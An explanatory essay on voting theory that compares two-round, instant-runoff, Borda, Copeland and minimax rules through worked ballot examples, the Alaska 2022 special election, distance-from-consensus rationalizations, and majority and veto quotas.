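# Majority will and broad support in Condorcet, Copeland, Borda, STV, instant-runoff and two-round voting

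## How does each rule turn the same ballots into a winner?

A voting rule turns ballots into a winner, and the study of such rules is called social choice theory. With only two candidates, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the one more voters prefer wins. Once there is a third candidate, "what the majority wants" no longer has a single meaning, and several sensible rules can elect different people from the same ballots. The rules most often discussed as ways to reconcile a majority's wishes with broad acceptance are the two-round system, instant runoff, the single transferable vote, the Borda count and the Condorcet methods, which include Copeland's rule.

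Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and gives outright victory to a winning or tied candidate who then gains a supporter. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) sketch the proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. To illustrate it, suppose that 60 voters prefer A, 40 prefer B, and a rule meeting these conditions lets B win. Because the rule treats both candidates alike, it must let A win when 40 voters prefer A and 60 prefer B. Now let 20 of A's supporters switch to B in the original election. B was already winning and has gained support, so B must win outright with 40 voters for A and 60 for B. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that A must win with those votes.

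With more candidates, there are theorems of this kind for the Borda count, Copeland's rule and instant runoff, each starting from different requirements. Because the axioms alone don't determine which rule to use, we have to look at how the rules work.

### Ballots, majorities and cycles

All of these rules can use ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates in order, starting with their first preference. Many voters rank only some of the candidates, producing a truncated ballot. The voter is then usually assumed to prefer every ranked candidate to every unranked one, and to have no preference among the unranked candidates.

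Ranked ballots also determine the result of every possible two-candidate contest. Candidate A beats candidate B by a pairwise majority if more than half of the voters who rank one above the other put A higher. A voter who left both off the ballot is not counted in that comparison. A Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), is a candidate who beats every other candidate in this way.

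There may be no such candidate. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, and it can occur even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other candidate.

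Cycles cannot occur if all voters place the candidates on the same left–right scale and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own position. The median voter's favourite then beats every other candidate head-to-head, a result that Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, count among the field's founding theorems. Real electorates may not meet this condition, so every Condorcet method needs a way to handle cycles.

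### Nineteen ballots, five counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with nineteen voters and four candidates in which the two runoff rules elect different winners. The example also contains a majority cycle, which makes it useful for the remaining rules.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

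In the **two-round system**, each voter names one candidate. A candidate with more than half the votes wins immediately; otherwise the top two go to a second round. The system developed in France, which elects its president this way. Here A has 7 first preferences, B has 5, D has 4 and C has 3, so A and B advance. If voters follow their rankings in the second round, C's three supporters vote for A and D's four vote for B, so A wins 10 to 9.

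**Instant runoff.** Voters rank the candidates once. If nobody has a majority of first preferences, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. A ballot that ranks no remaining candidate is exhausted and no longer counts. The process repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots that still count. On the nineteen ballots, C is eliminated first and C's three ballots move to D, who now has 7. B is then last with 5 and is eliminated. Those five ballots rank C next, but C is already out, so they also move to D, who beats A by 12 to 7.

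Instant-runoff and two-round voting have therefore elected different people from the same ballots, although both hold something like a run-off. This can happen only with four or more candidates, because with three, removing the last candidate leaves the top two.

Instant runoff, which Americans generally call ranked choice voting, comes from the single transferable vote, a rule for filling several seats. The English lawyer Thomas Hare described that rule in the 1850s, and Carl Andræ had proposed a similar system in Denmark in 1855. The MIT Election Lab traces the single-seat version to William Robert Ware, an architect and MIT professor who adapted Hare's rule for elections at Harvard College in the 1870s.

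At each stage, these two counts depend only on the name at the top of each ballot. The others depend on pairwise contests, and one table is enough to apply all three rules. Each row shows how many of the nineteen voters rank that candidate above each of the others.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Sum of votes | Contests won | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 7 | 7 | 24 | 1 | by 5 |
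| B | 9 | – | 16 | 12 | 37 | 2 | by 1 |
| C | 12 | 3 | – | 15 | 30 | 2 | by 13 |
| D | 12 | 7 | 4 | – | 23 | 1 | by 11 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

**Borda count.** Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower, so with four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. The highest total wins. Each point is also a vote for that candidate in one pairwise contest, so a candidate's Borda score is the sum of their row of pairwise votes. B wins with 37 points.

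The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda pointed out this equivalence himself in 1770, according to McLean, Lorrey and Colomer's *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*. He presented his ideas to the Academy of Sciences in Paris that year. The Academy published them as *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin* in its volume for 1781, which came out in 1784, according to the mathematician Janet Barnett. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had already proposed the rule in the 1430s for choosing the Holy Roman Emperor. His version gave 1 point for last place instead of 0, which doesn't change the order of the candidates as long as everybody ranks all of them.

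**Copeland's rule** gives a candidate one point for each pairwise contest won and half a point for each tie, regardless of the margin. On the nineteen ballots, B and C win two contests each, so they tie for first. Making every group of voters a thousand times larger would not change the scores. If there are only three candidates and they form a cycle, each wins once and all three tie. Copeland's rule therefore needs a tie-break, which often decides the winner when there is a cycle.

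Arthur Copeland, an American mathematician, presented the rule in a lecture in 1951. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan theologian and missionary, had designed nearly the same rule in the thirteenth century for electing prelates. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, translate his instructions, written between 1274 and 1283. Two candidates at a time left the hall. The others said on oath which of the two was worthier, and an official put a dot beside the winner's letter. If the votes were equal, both candidates received a dot, whereas the modern rule would give each half a point. The candidate with the most dots won the office. If candidates tied for the most dots, the others voted again, and if that didn't break the tie, the electors drew lots.

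Nicholas of Cusa knew one of Llull's schemes, and the only surviving copy is apparently in Nicholas's handwriting. McLean and colleagues think he deliberately rejected it in favour of adding up points, so the disagreement over whether to count wins or points may date back to the 1430s.

**Minimax.** This rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. B wins because B's only loss is by one vote, to A, while every other candidate has lost to someone by at least five. Holliday and Pacuit give an equivalent description: the minimax winner is the candidate who needs the fewest additional voters to become the Condorcet winner. B would need two more ballots with B on top, while A would need six, D twelve and C fourteen.

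Minimax comes from papers by Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977, though with three candidates it apparently agrees with what Condorcet himself recommended for a cycle. Several more elaborate Condorcet methods, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's beat path, also elect the minimax winner when there are only three candidates, apart from ties. Duncan Black's method does not always do so, because it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count.

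Condorcet methods differ in how they handle cycles. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, so they have a higher Copeland score than anyone else and are the only candidate with no defeat for minimax to measure. Every Condorcet method elects that candidate by definition. Borda and the runoff rules can disagree with Condorcet methods even when the majorities don't form a cycle.

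Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters. One ranks the candidates A, C, B, D; one ranks them A, C, D, B; four rank them C, A, B, D; and five rank them B, D, A, C. A beats B by 6 to 5, C by 7 to 4 and D by 6 to 5, so A wins under Copeland's rule, minimax and the other Condorcet methods. The Borda count elects B, with 20 points to A's 19. B loses to A and C by one vote each, but its 10-to-1 win over D gives it enough points to finish first. Instant runoff eliminates D and then A, whom only two voters rank first, and elects C over B by 6 to 5. A two-round vote also elects C.

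Borda and Condorcet would have disagreed about which candidate should have won, and their successors still do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Dummett and Donald Saari on Borda's side, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams on Condorcet's. Borda's defenders think it would be foolish to ignore the 10–1 result as evidence about B, while a defender of Condorcet can answer that it is mostly evidence about D.

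### Alaska, August 2022

In Alaska's special election of 16 August 2022, the rules do not all pick the same winner. A real example like this is more useful than invented ballots, which can make any rule look bad. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recounts the background. Don Young, who had long held the state's seat in the US House of Representatives, had died in office, and about 190,000 people voted in the election to replace him. It was Alaska's first election to use instant runoff, which voters had approved in a 2020 referendum. Mary Peltola, a Democrat and former state representative, faced two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich III, who came from a well-known political family. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn.

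Alaska published the record of every ballot, so anyone can recount the election under another rule. The following table comes from Clelland (2023), *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, and excludes write-in candidates.

| First preference | Second preference | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |
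| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |

The state's instructions don't fully specify how to read irregular ballots, so Clelland interpreted the unclear ones in a way that made the totals match the official results. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) had independently done the same in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, and got the same nine numbers. The table counts voters who ranked two candidates together with those who ranked all three, because with three candidates the first two places determine the last.

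Peltola led on first preferences with 75,799, or 40.2 per cent of the 188,582 ballots. Palin had 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Nobody had a majority, so the instant-runoff count eliminated Begich. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola and 11,290 were exhausted. Peltola won the seat by 91,266 to 86,026.

Under a two-round system, the same two women would have advanced, and Peltola would have won with the same vote totals if everyone had voted according to these rankings. But a real second round would have required voters to return to the polls, and some might have stayed home or changed their minds.

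The pairwise contests come out differently. Adding up every ballot that ranks one of the two candidates above the other gives:

| Contest | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich beats Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 21,272 |
| Begich beats Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Peltola beats Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich is the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule elects him with two pairwise wins, to Peltola's one and Palin's none. Minimax also elects him because he has no defeats, while Peltola's only defeat is by 8,408 votes and Palin's worst is by 37,599. Since there is no cycle, every other Condorcet method elects him too.

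The rules produce different results because they count different second preferences. On 81,456 ballots, voters ranked Begich second, behind Peltola or Palin, and those rankings decide both of his pairwise victories. The instant-runoff count did not use them, because Begich had too few first preferences to avoid elimination in the first round, and Peltola and Palin both stayed in until the end. Only the second preferences of Begich's own voters affected the official result.

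Whether Peltola or Begich had a "majority" depends on which ballots are counted. Peltola's 91,266 votes were 51.5 per cent of the ballots still in play in the final round but 48.4 per cent of the 188,582 in the first, as Clelland points out against the common claim that instant runoff guarantees the winner a majority. Similarly, the 87,859 voters who preferred Begich to Peltola were 52.5 per cent of those who ranked one above the other but only 46.6 per cent of all voters. Those who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between the other two, and their number was more than twice Begich's margin over Peltola.

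Like any recount of this sort, the table shows only what each rule does with these ballots, not what would have happened in Alaska under that rule. These voters filled in their ballots for instant runoff. Under another rule, they might have ranked the candidates differently, and the candidates might have campaigned differently. Graham-Squire and McCune also observe that if Begich had won, Peltola's supporters would surely have protested. She had the most first preferences, nearly 22,000 more than he did.

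### What an unranked candidate scores under Borda

Begich also wins the Borda count, but Borda's scale assumes that every voter ranks every candidate. In Alaska, 56,309 voters, three in ten, ranked only one. To calculate the Borda result, we must first decide how many points such a ballot gives the other two candidates, a decision the other rules don't require.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compare three answers. They use Nicholas of Cusa's scale, in which last place earns 1 point. For a voter who ranks three candidates out of five the three versions work like this:

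| Version | Ranked candidates | Each unranked candidate | Points on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Modified | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaged | 5, 4, 3 | 1.5 | 15 |

If a Borda count makes no adjustment for incomplete ballots, ranked candidates keep their full points and unranked candidates get none. This rewards voters for ranking fewer candidates. In a field of five, a ballot with one name on it puts that candidate five points ahead of every rival, while a complete ballot puts the first choice only one point ahead of the second. If enough voters notice this and rank only their favorite, the election becomes a count of first preferences.

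The modified count, by contrast, starts the scale from the number of candidates the voter has ranked. A favourite ranked alone receives 1 point, and a voter must rank all five candidates to give a favourite 5 points. Voters who have no view about the lower places must invent one or lose influence.

The averaged count, which Dummett proposed, shares the leftover points equally among the unranked candidates. Fox and Bruyns favour it because it gives every ballot the same total number of points. It also fits the pairwise reading of Borda best, because it amounts to giving each candidate half a vote in every contest between two unranked candidates.

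Begich wins the Alaska special election under all three versions. The averaged count gives him 400,369.5 points, Peltola 375,646 and Palin 355,962.5. Begich leads Peltola by 331,011 to 284,939 in the untreated count and by 233,616 to 202,658 in the modified count. Fox and Bruyns read the irregular ballots slightly differently from Clelland and include 81 more ballots. Their totals also imply 47,470 ballots ranking Peltola first and Begich second, but the ballot table in their paper prints 47,407. Neither discrepancy changes the result. Averaged scoring puts Begich 24,587.5 points ahead of Peltola on Clelland's ballots and 24,723.5 ahead on Fox and Bruyns's figures.

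The choice of version can decide an election, however, as it would have in Alaska's House District 6 the same year. The Republican Sarah Vance had 4,960 of 9,519 first preferences, an outright majority, against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. The untreated Borda count elects Vance, but the averaged and modified counts elect Flora. Most of Vance's supporters, 3,907 of them, ranked only her. Each of those ballots puts her ahead of Flora by 3 points in the untreated count, 1.5 in the averaged count and 1 in the modified count. Another 2,118 voters ranked Flora first and Bryant second, and each of their ballots puts Flora at least 2 points ahead of Vance in all three versions. The election used instant runoff, so Vance's majority won her the seat in the first round.

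## What counts as a strong minority, a weak majority and a consensus?

One person may see Vance's defeat under two of the three Borda counts as unfairly denying a majority its choice, while another may see it as a narrow majority giving way to a candidate with wider support. They disagree partly about words, since a minority can be strong, and a majority weak, in several ways. Ranked ballots record only some of these.

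A minority can be strong because it is large or because it is united. In the August 2022 special election, Peltola had the largest group of first-choice supporters, with 40.2 per cent of voters. Party labels don't always show how united a group is. The two Republicans, Palin and Begich, had 59.8 per cent of first preferences between them, but only 61,102 voters, or 32.4 per cent, ranked both of them above Peltola. The others who chose a Republican first either ranked nobody else or put Peltola second. Social choice theorists call a group of voters a solid coalition if they all rank the same set of candidates, in any order, above everyone else. Peltola's supporters were a larger solid coalition than the voters who ranked both Republicans above her.

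A minority may care a great deal about the result while the majority hardly minds. A ranked ballot doesn't record this difference in intensity, since a voter who loves A and can't stand B ranks them the same way as one who only slightly prefers A.

A majority can be weak because it is narrow, like 51 to 49, or because it is lukewarm, which again the ballots don't show. Begich's majorities over Peltola and Palin were weak in another way, since no single majority preferred him to both. Only the 53,810 voters who ranked him first belonged to both majorities. Palin's supporters supplied the rest of his majority over Peltola, and Peltola's supporters supplied the rest of his majority over Palin.

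### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose 51 voters rank three candidates in the order A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, A gets 2 points from each of the 51 voters and none from the rest, for a total of 102. B wins with 149 points, 51 from the larger group and 98 from the smaller, and C gets 49.

The other single-winner rules all elect A. A has a majority of first preferences, so A wins at the first count under instant runoff and the two-round system. A also beats each rival with the votes of those same 51 people, so every Condorcet method elects A too. This majority is narrow and may be lukewarm, but unlike Begich's, it consists of the same people against every rival.

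The case for A naturally starts with May's theorem. If C had not stood, any rule that met May's conditions would have elected A, and the Borda count would have done so by 51 points to 49. All 100 voters rank C below B, so it seems odd that C's entry can make B win.

May's theorem doesn't rule this out, however, because it covers only two candidates. To extend the argument to three, a majoritarian must also assume that the choice between A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that, with three or more candidates, no ranked voting rule can always satisfy it and also respect every unanimous preference, unless one voter dictates the result. So majoritarians can't fully satisfy this condition either. Instant runoff violated it in Alaska, where the same ballots would have elected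 Begich if Palin had not stood. Condorcet methods meet a weaker condition. If there is a Condorcet winner, withdrawing a losing candidate never changes the result.

A's supporters can also complain that Borda gives voters unequal weight. Each of the 51 puts A one point ahead of B, while each of the 49 puts B two points ahead of A. In the contest between A and B, a minority voter therefore counts twice as much as a majority voter, only because the minority ranks C between B and A. Borda's defenders can answer that voters have equal weight across all three pairwise contests, since each voter casts one vote in each contest and the Borda count adds up these votes.

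Condorcet's criticism of Borda went further than defending first-preference majorities. Malanowski (2024), in *Conquering the Multiverse*, illustrates it with eleven voters. Four rank the candidates Alice, Bob, Charlie; three rank them Bob, Charlie, Alice; two rank them Bob, Alice, Charlie; and two rank them Charlie, Alice, Bob. Bob wins the Borda count with 14 points to Alice's 12 and also has the most first preferences. But six voters prefer Alice to Bob, and six prefer her to Charlie. Agreeing with Condorcet that Alice should win means accepting a majority like Begich's, because only the four voters who rank Alice first belong to both groups of six. Someone can think that A should win with 51 first preferences and still be unsure whether Alice should win.

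Borda was criticising plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first preferences wins, rather than majority rule. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Plurality elects A with four votes, although the other five voters all put A last. The Borda count can never elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, as A does here. Borda's defenders argue that if lower preferences matter when the leader has 44 per cent of the vote, as in this example, they should still matter when the leader has 51 per cent.

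The philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar complaint about the single transferable vote, from which instant runoff derives. Fox and Bruyns quote his objection that it "takes into account only the first choices of some voters" but the lower choices of others. In the 51 to 49 election, instant runoff uses nobody's lower choices, so the count is the same whether or not 51 voters put B second and 49 put A last.

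The mathematician Donald Saari argues that some groups of voters are so evenly divided that they amount to a tie and should not affect the result. If nine voters join the hundred, three might rank the candidates A, C, B, three C, B, A, and three B, A, C. Each candidate is then first, second and last on three of the new ballots. The Borda count gives each candidate nine more points, so B stays 47 points ahead of A. But A's majority over B becomes a defeat by 55 to 54, and instant runoff, the two-round system and every Condorcet method switch from A to B. A majoritarian can reply that what matters is the choice between A and B, and that the nine are not tied on it, since six of them prefer B. That seems a fair answer, although it means a majority as narrow as A's can depend on voters who, taken together, favour no candidate.

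Peter Emerson, who founded the de Borda Institute in Northern Ireland, makes a more political case for what he calls consensus voting. He argues that in a divided society, the larger community can win a majority vote without the smaller one's support. Under a points system, each side has a reason to seek the other's second and third preferences. He favours the modified Borda count, which also gives voters a reason to rank the other side's options.

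*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a result goes against a majority. The score is based on the pair of candidates whose order in the final result has the least support among voters. If fewer than half agree with that order, the score is the share who agree divided by the share who disagree. A result that overrules no majority scores 1, and one that overrules a unanimous electorate scores 0. When the Borda count places B above A, against the preference of the 51, it scores 49/51, or 0.96, so by this measure it wrongs the majority only slightly. A majoritarian would say that an election needs some threshold, and that one half is the only one that treats both sides alike.

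### Does a lower rank mean a stronger feeling?

Ranked ballots don't show how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, so they can't establish the usual defence of B, which is that the 51 give up little while the 49 gain a lot. Suppose voters could also rate the candidates from 0 to 100, and that one person's ratings could be compared with another's. Two electorates could then cast the same ranked ballots but give very different ratings. In the first, the 51 rate A at 100, B at 90 and C at 0, while the 49 rate B at 100, C at 50 and A at 0, so B averages 94.9 and A averages 51. In the second, the 51 rate B at 10 and the 49 rate C at 95 and A at 90, with the other ratings unchanged, so A averages 95.1 and B averages 54.1.

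The Borda count elects B in both cases, which is badly wrong in the second. The majority rules elect A in both, which is just as wrong in the first. A rule that uses only rankings can't tell the two electorates apart, so these cases give little reason to prefer majority rule to Borda, though they are a good reason not to describe Borda points as a measure of feeling.

Borda's defenders can still argue that a rank is evidence of intensity, even if it isn't a measure of it. If a voter's ratings of three candidates were independent random numbers, spread evenly from 0 to 100, the highest would average 75, the middle one 50 and the lowest 25. These steps are equal, like those on Borda's scale, and they would be equal for any number of candidates. On that assumption, a voter who ranks another candidate between B and A probably sees a bigger gap between B and A than a voter who ranks them next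 to each other.

The economist Eric Maskin turned this idea into an axiom. As Sana and colleagues explain, he relaxes Arrow's premise so that the choice between two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. This condition can be used to single out the Borda count. In the 51 to 49 election, only the minority ranks another candidate, C, between B and A, so the condition allows a rule to treat the two groups differently.

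The assumption about the candidates is weak because they don't enter a race at random. If C is B's party colleague and holds nearly the same views, ranking C between B and A shows very little about how much the 49 dislike A. The axiom assumes that gaps in a ranking carry information about intensity, but whether they do depends on who is standing. Researchers who want to compare the rules by voters' actual gains and losses have to add something to the rankings, often a model in which each voter's loss is the distance to the winner.

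### Distance from agreement

"Consensus" is as vague as the other terms. B is nobody's last choice, but the 51 might still find B intolerable. One branch of social choice theory defines the word more exactly. In *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko call a class of elections a consensus if the winner of each seems beyond dispute. In any other election, the winner is the candidate who becomes the consensus choice with the smallest change to the election. The voting rule therefore depends on what counts as a consensus and how change is measured.

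For the Borda count, agreement means that everyone ranks the same candidate first, and the unit of change is a swap of two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. The proof is short:

1. Among m candidates, the one in place k needs k − 1 swaps to reach the top and receives m − k points, and these two numbers always add up to m − 1.
2. Over n ballots, a candidate's Borda score is therefore n(m − 1) minus the number of swaps needed, so the highest score goes to the candidate who needs the fewest.

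In the 51 to 49 election, n(m − 1) is 200. B needs 51 swaps, one on each of 51 ballots, so it has 200 − 51 = 149 points, as calculated earlier. A needs 98 swaps, two on each of 49 ballots, so it has 200 − 98 = 102 points.

*Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) describes Copeland's rule in the same way. Here, agreement means having a Condorcet winner, and the unit of change is the result of one pairwise contest. A candidate's Copeland score is m − 1 minus the number of results that must be reversed before that candidate beats everyone, with a tie counting as half a reversal. B needs one reversal and C needs two. Margins don't matter, so reversing A's 51 to 49 win over B counts the same as reversing B's 100 to 0 win over C.

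Other combinations give other rules. The table shows how much change each candidate needs in the 51 to 49 election, and the candidate with the lowest number wins.

| Agreement sought | Unit of change | A | B | C | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first preference | Ballots altered | 49 | 51 | 100 | Plurality |
| Same first preference | Swaps | 98 | 51 | 151 | Borda |
| Same complete ranking | Swaps | 98 | 100 | 200 | Kemeny |
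| A Condorcet winner | Results reversed | 0 | 1 | 2 | Copeland |
| A Condorcet winner | Swaps | 0 | 2 | 53 | Dodgson |
| A Condorcet winner | Voters added | 0 | 3 | 101 | Minimax |

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, also counts the swaps needed to reach unanimity, but it elects A where Borda elects B. Under Borda, voters need to agree only on the winner, so the 49 can keep C above A once everyone has put B first. Under Kemeny's rule, voters need to agree on a complete ranking. Getting all of them to A, B, C takes 98 swaps, while B, A, C takes 100. Whether a consensus rule elects B therefore depends on how much voters have to agree on.

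Elkind and colleagues also try a compromise between Borda and majority rule. They keep Borda's swaps but require only that more than half the voters rank the candidate first. This amounts to adding up each candidate's best scores from a bare majority of the ballots, here 51. A gets 102, B gets 100 and C gets 49, so A wins. A candidate with a majority of first preferences always wins under this rule. Its defect, which the Borda count doesn't share, is that copying every ballot the same number of times can change the winner.

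### Where instant runoff fits

Lerer and Nitzan (1985) and Campbell and Nitzan (1986) showed that essentially every voting rule can be described in terms of distance from consensus if we can define distance however we like. Such a description is therefore informative only if the distance makes sense independently of the rule.

Instant runoff fits this approach poorly. Tommi Meskanen and Hannu Nurmi found a distance that produces it when the goal is a unanimous first preference. Elkind and colleagues, who call the rule STV even with one seat, accept this result but describe it as distance rationalization "in the weakest possible sense". They looked for a more natural distance that measures the change on each ballot and then combines the changes. It had to treat all candidates and all voters alike, and the total could not fall when the change on any ballot grew. They proved that no such distance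 produces instant runoff or the two-round system, whether the goal is a shared ranking, a shared first preference or a majority of first preferences. The goal can't be a Condorcet winner either, because both rules sometimes reject that candidate.

The proof for a shared ranking needs only three candidates. Suppose seven voters rank them A, B, C, seven rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Instant runoff eliminates C and elects A by 8 to 7. If the last voter changes to C, B, A, B wins by 8 to 7. A is closest to agreement in the first election only if reversing the ranking A, B, C counts as a smaller change than swapping its top two candidates, and B is closest in the second only if reversing it counts as a larger change. No distance can satisfy both conditions. The two-round system gives the same results with three candidates, so the proof covers it too.

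In *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko combined this test with Condorcet's idea that votes are imperfect judgements about which candidate is best. A rule passes the second test if, for some pattern of voter error, it always picks the ranking most likely to be correct. Borda passes but Copeland's rule does not, so Condorcet's view of voting doesn't necessarily favour Condorcet methods. The error pattern behind Borda has no simple interpretation, whereas the one behind Kemeny's rule is that each voter is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly. The paper ranks four rules on both tests together, with Kemeny's first, plurality a close second, and instant runoff "failing the test completely".

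Plurality ranks high for its fit with the theory of consensus, but Malanowski mentions a 2010 poll of 22 voting experts in which none approved of it. Instant runoff's failure to fit the theory is therefore weak evidence that it elects the wrong people.

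## How large must a group be to elect or to block a candidate?

Another way to compare the rules is by how many voters must agree to be certain of electing or blocking a candidate. Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, measure this with two numbers for each rule.

When a solid coalition backs k of the m candidates, the majority quota is the share of voters it must exceed to guarantee that one of those k candidates wins, however its members order them and however everyone else votes. The veto quota is the share a group must exceed to guarantee the defeat of all l candidates whom its members jointly rank at the bottom.

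Blocking a set of candidates means electing someone outside it. In an election with m candidates, voters who rank the same l candidates at the bottom also rank the other m − l on top. With five candidates, the share of voters needed to block two is therefore the share needed to elect one of the other three.

Theorists had mostly asked yes-or-no questions about such groups. The majority criterion requires that a candidate wins if more than half the voters rank them first. The solid-majority criterion extends this to sets of candidates, so if more than half the voters rank the same set above all other candidates, someone from that set must win. The majority-loser criterion requires that a candidate loses if more than half the voters rank them last. The quotas also measure how far a rule falls short when it fails one of these criteria.

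### Splitting the vote

Under plurality, the majority quota is k/(k + 1). If a larger share of voters back the same k candidates, at least one of the k has more than 1/(k + 1) of all first preferences. The candidates outside the set together have less than 1/(k + 1), so none of them can win. A smaller share is not always enough. For example, when k = 3, if just under three-quarters of voters split evenly among the three candidates and the rest unite behind a fourth, the fourth wins.

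The two-round system has a quota of k/(k + 2) if k is at least 2 and there are at least two outsiders. If a coalition exceeds that share, at least one of its k candidates has more than 1/(k + 2) of first preferences. The outsiders together have less than 2/(k + 2), so at most one of them can do as well, and at least one backed candidate reaches the second round. If the other finalist is an outsider, the backed candidate wins because the coalition has more than half the votes.

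If there is only one outsider, one of the k always reaches the second round, so half of the voters is enough. Half is also the quota for a single favourite, because a third of first preferences secures a place in the second round but winning that round takes a majority.

Kondratev and Nesterov apply this to nominations. A party with just over half the voters can safely run two candidates under the two-round system and any number under instant runoff, but under plurality it needs two-thirds of the voters to run two safely. Their example assumes that the party's voters rank all its candidates above all others. Many voters who ranked a Republican first in Alaska's special election did not do this.

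### Where half is always enough

Instant runoff has a quota of one half for any number of candidates. The coalition's ballots cannot pass to an outsider as long as one of its candidates remains. If all but one of its candidates are eliminated, the last one has all the coalition's ballots, which is more than half, and wins.

Copeland's rule has the same quota for a different reason. Each of the k candidates whom a solid majority backs beats all m − k outsiders, and so scores at least m − k. An outsider loses to all k of them, and so scores at most m − k − 1. More generally, the Copeland winner comes from the top cycle, the smallest set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. Any rule that chooses only from the top cycle meets the solid-majority criterion. These rules include ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule.

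Not every Condorcet method does. The minimax quota is (k − 1)/k for two or more candidates. In a profile like the one in Kondratev and Nesterov's proof, 18 of 30 voters put D last, with six ranking the others A, B, C, six B, C, A and six C, A, B. The remaining 12 put D first and divide equally among the same three orders. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 to 10, while D loses to each of them by 18 to 12. D's worst defeat is by six votes and each of the others' is by ten, so minimax elects D. The voters who rank D last make up 60 per cent of the total, but they needed more than two-thirds to be sure of blocking D.

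### What Borda asks of a majority

The Borda quota is (2m − k − 1)/(2m). To derive it, let a share q of voters back k candidates, and suppose everyone else ranks those k at the bottom and unites behind one outsider.

1. The outsider gets m − 1 points from each opponent of the coalition and at most m − k − 1 from each member, for an average of (1 − q)(m − 1) + q(m − k − 1) per voter.
2. The coalition does worst when its support is evenly spread. Each of its candidates then averages (2m − k − 1)/2 points from its members and (k − 1)/2 from everyone else.
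3. The outsider's average equals that of the backed candidates when q = (2m − k − 1)/(2m). Above that share, at least one backed candidate must finish ahead.

The quota for a single favourite is (m − 1)/m, or two-thirds with three candidates, so 51 voters could not elect A against 49 in the earlier example. With 67 voters against 33, A would have won by 134 points to 133.

The following table gives the quotas, in per cent, for an election with five candidates. Each column applies to both quotas. The last row is for the proportional veto core, a method designed to protect minorities, explained below.

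| Rule | Elect 1, block 4 | Elect one of 2, block 3 | Elect one of 3, block 2 | Elect one of 4, block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 50 | 66.7 | 75 | 80 |
| Two-round | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Instant runoff | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Copeland | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Minimax | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 75 |
| Black | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Borda | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Proportional veto core | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

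Under plurality, a bare majority can be sure of electing its shared favourite, but it may take four-fifths of voters to keep out a candidate they all dislike. Borda reverses these two thresholds.

### Fifty-seven per cent and four winners

Kondratev and Nesterov illustrate their measures with an invented electorate. With neutral labels, it looks like this:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
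| 22% | D, A, C, B, E |
| 21% | E, A, B, C, D |
| 18% | A, B, C, E, D |
| 19% | B, C, A, E, D |
| 20% | C, A, B, D, E |

The last three groups form a solid majority of 57 per cent for A, B and C, but plurality elects D with 22 per cent of first preferences. In a two-round vote, D and E advance and E wins by 58 to 42. The majority's votes are split three ways, and 57 per cent is below the quota for both rules.

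Instant runoff first eliminates A, whose votes go to B. It then eliminates C, whose votes also go to B because A is out. B then wins with 57 per cent, so the majority determines the winner, as the theorem guarantees.

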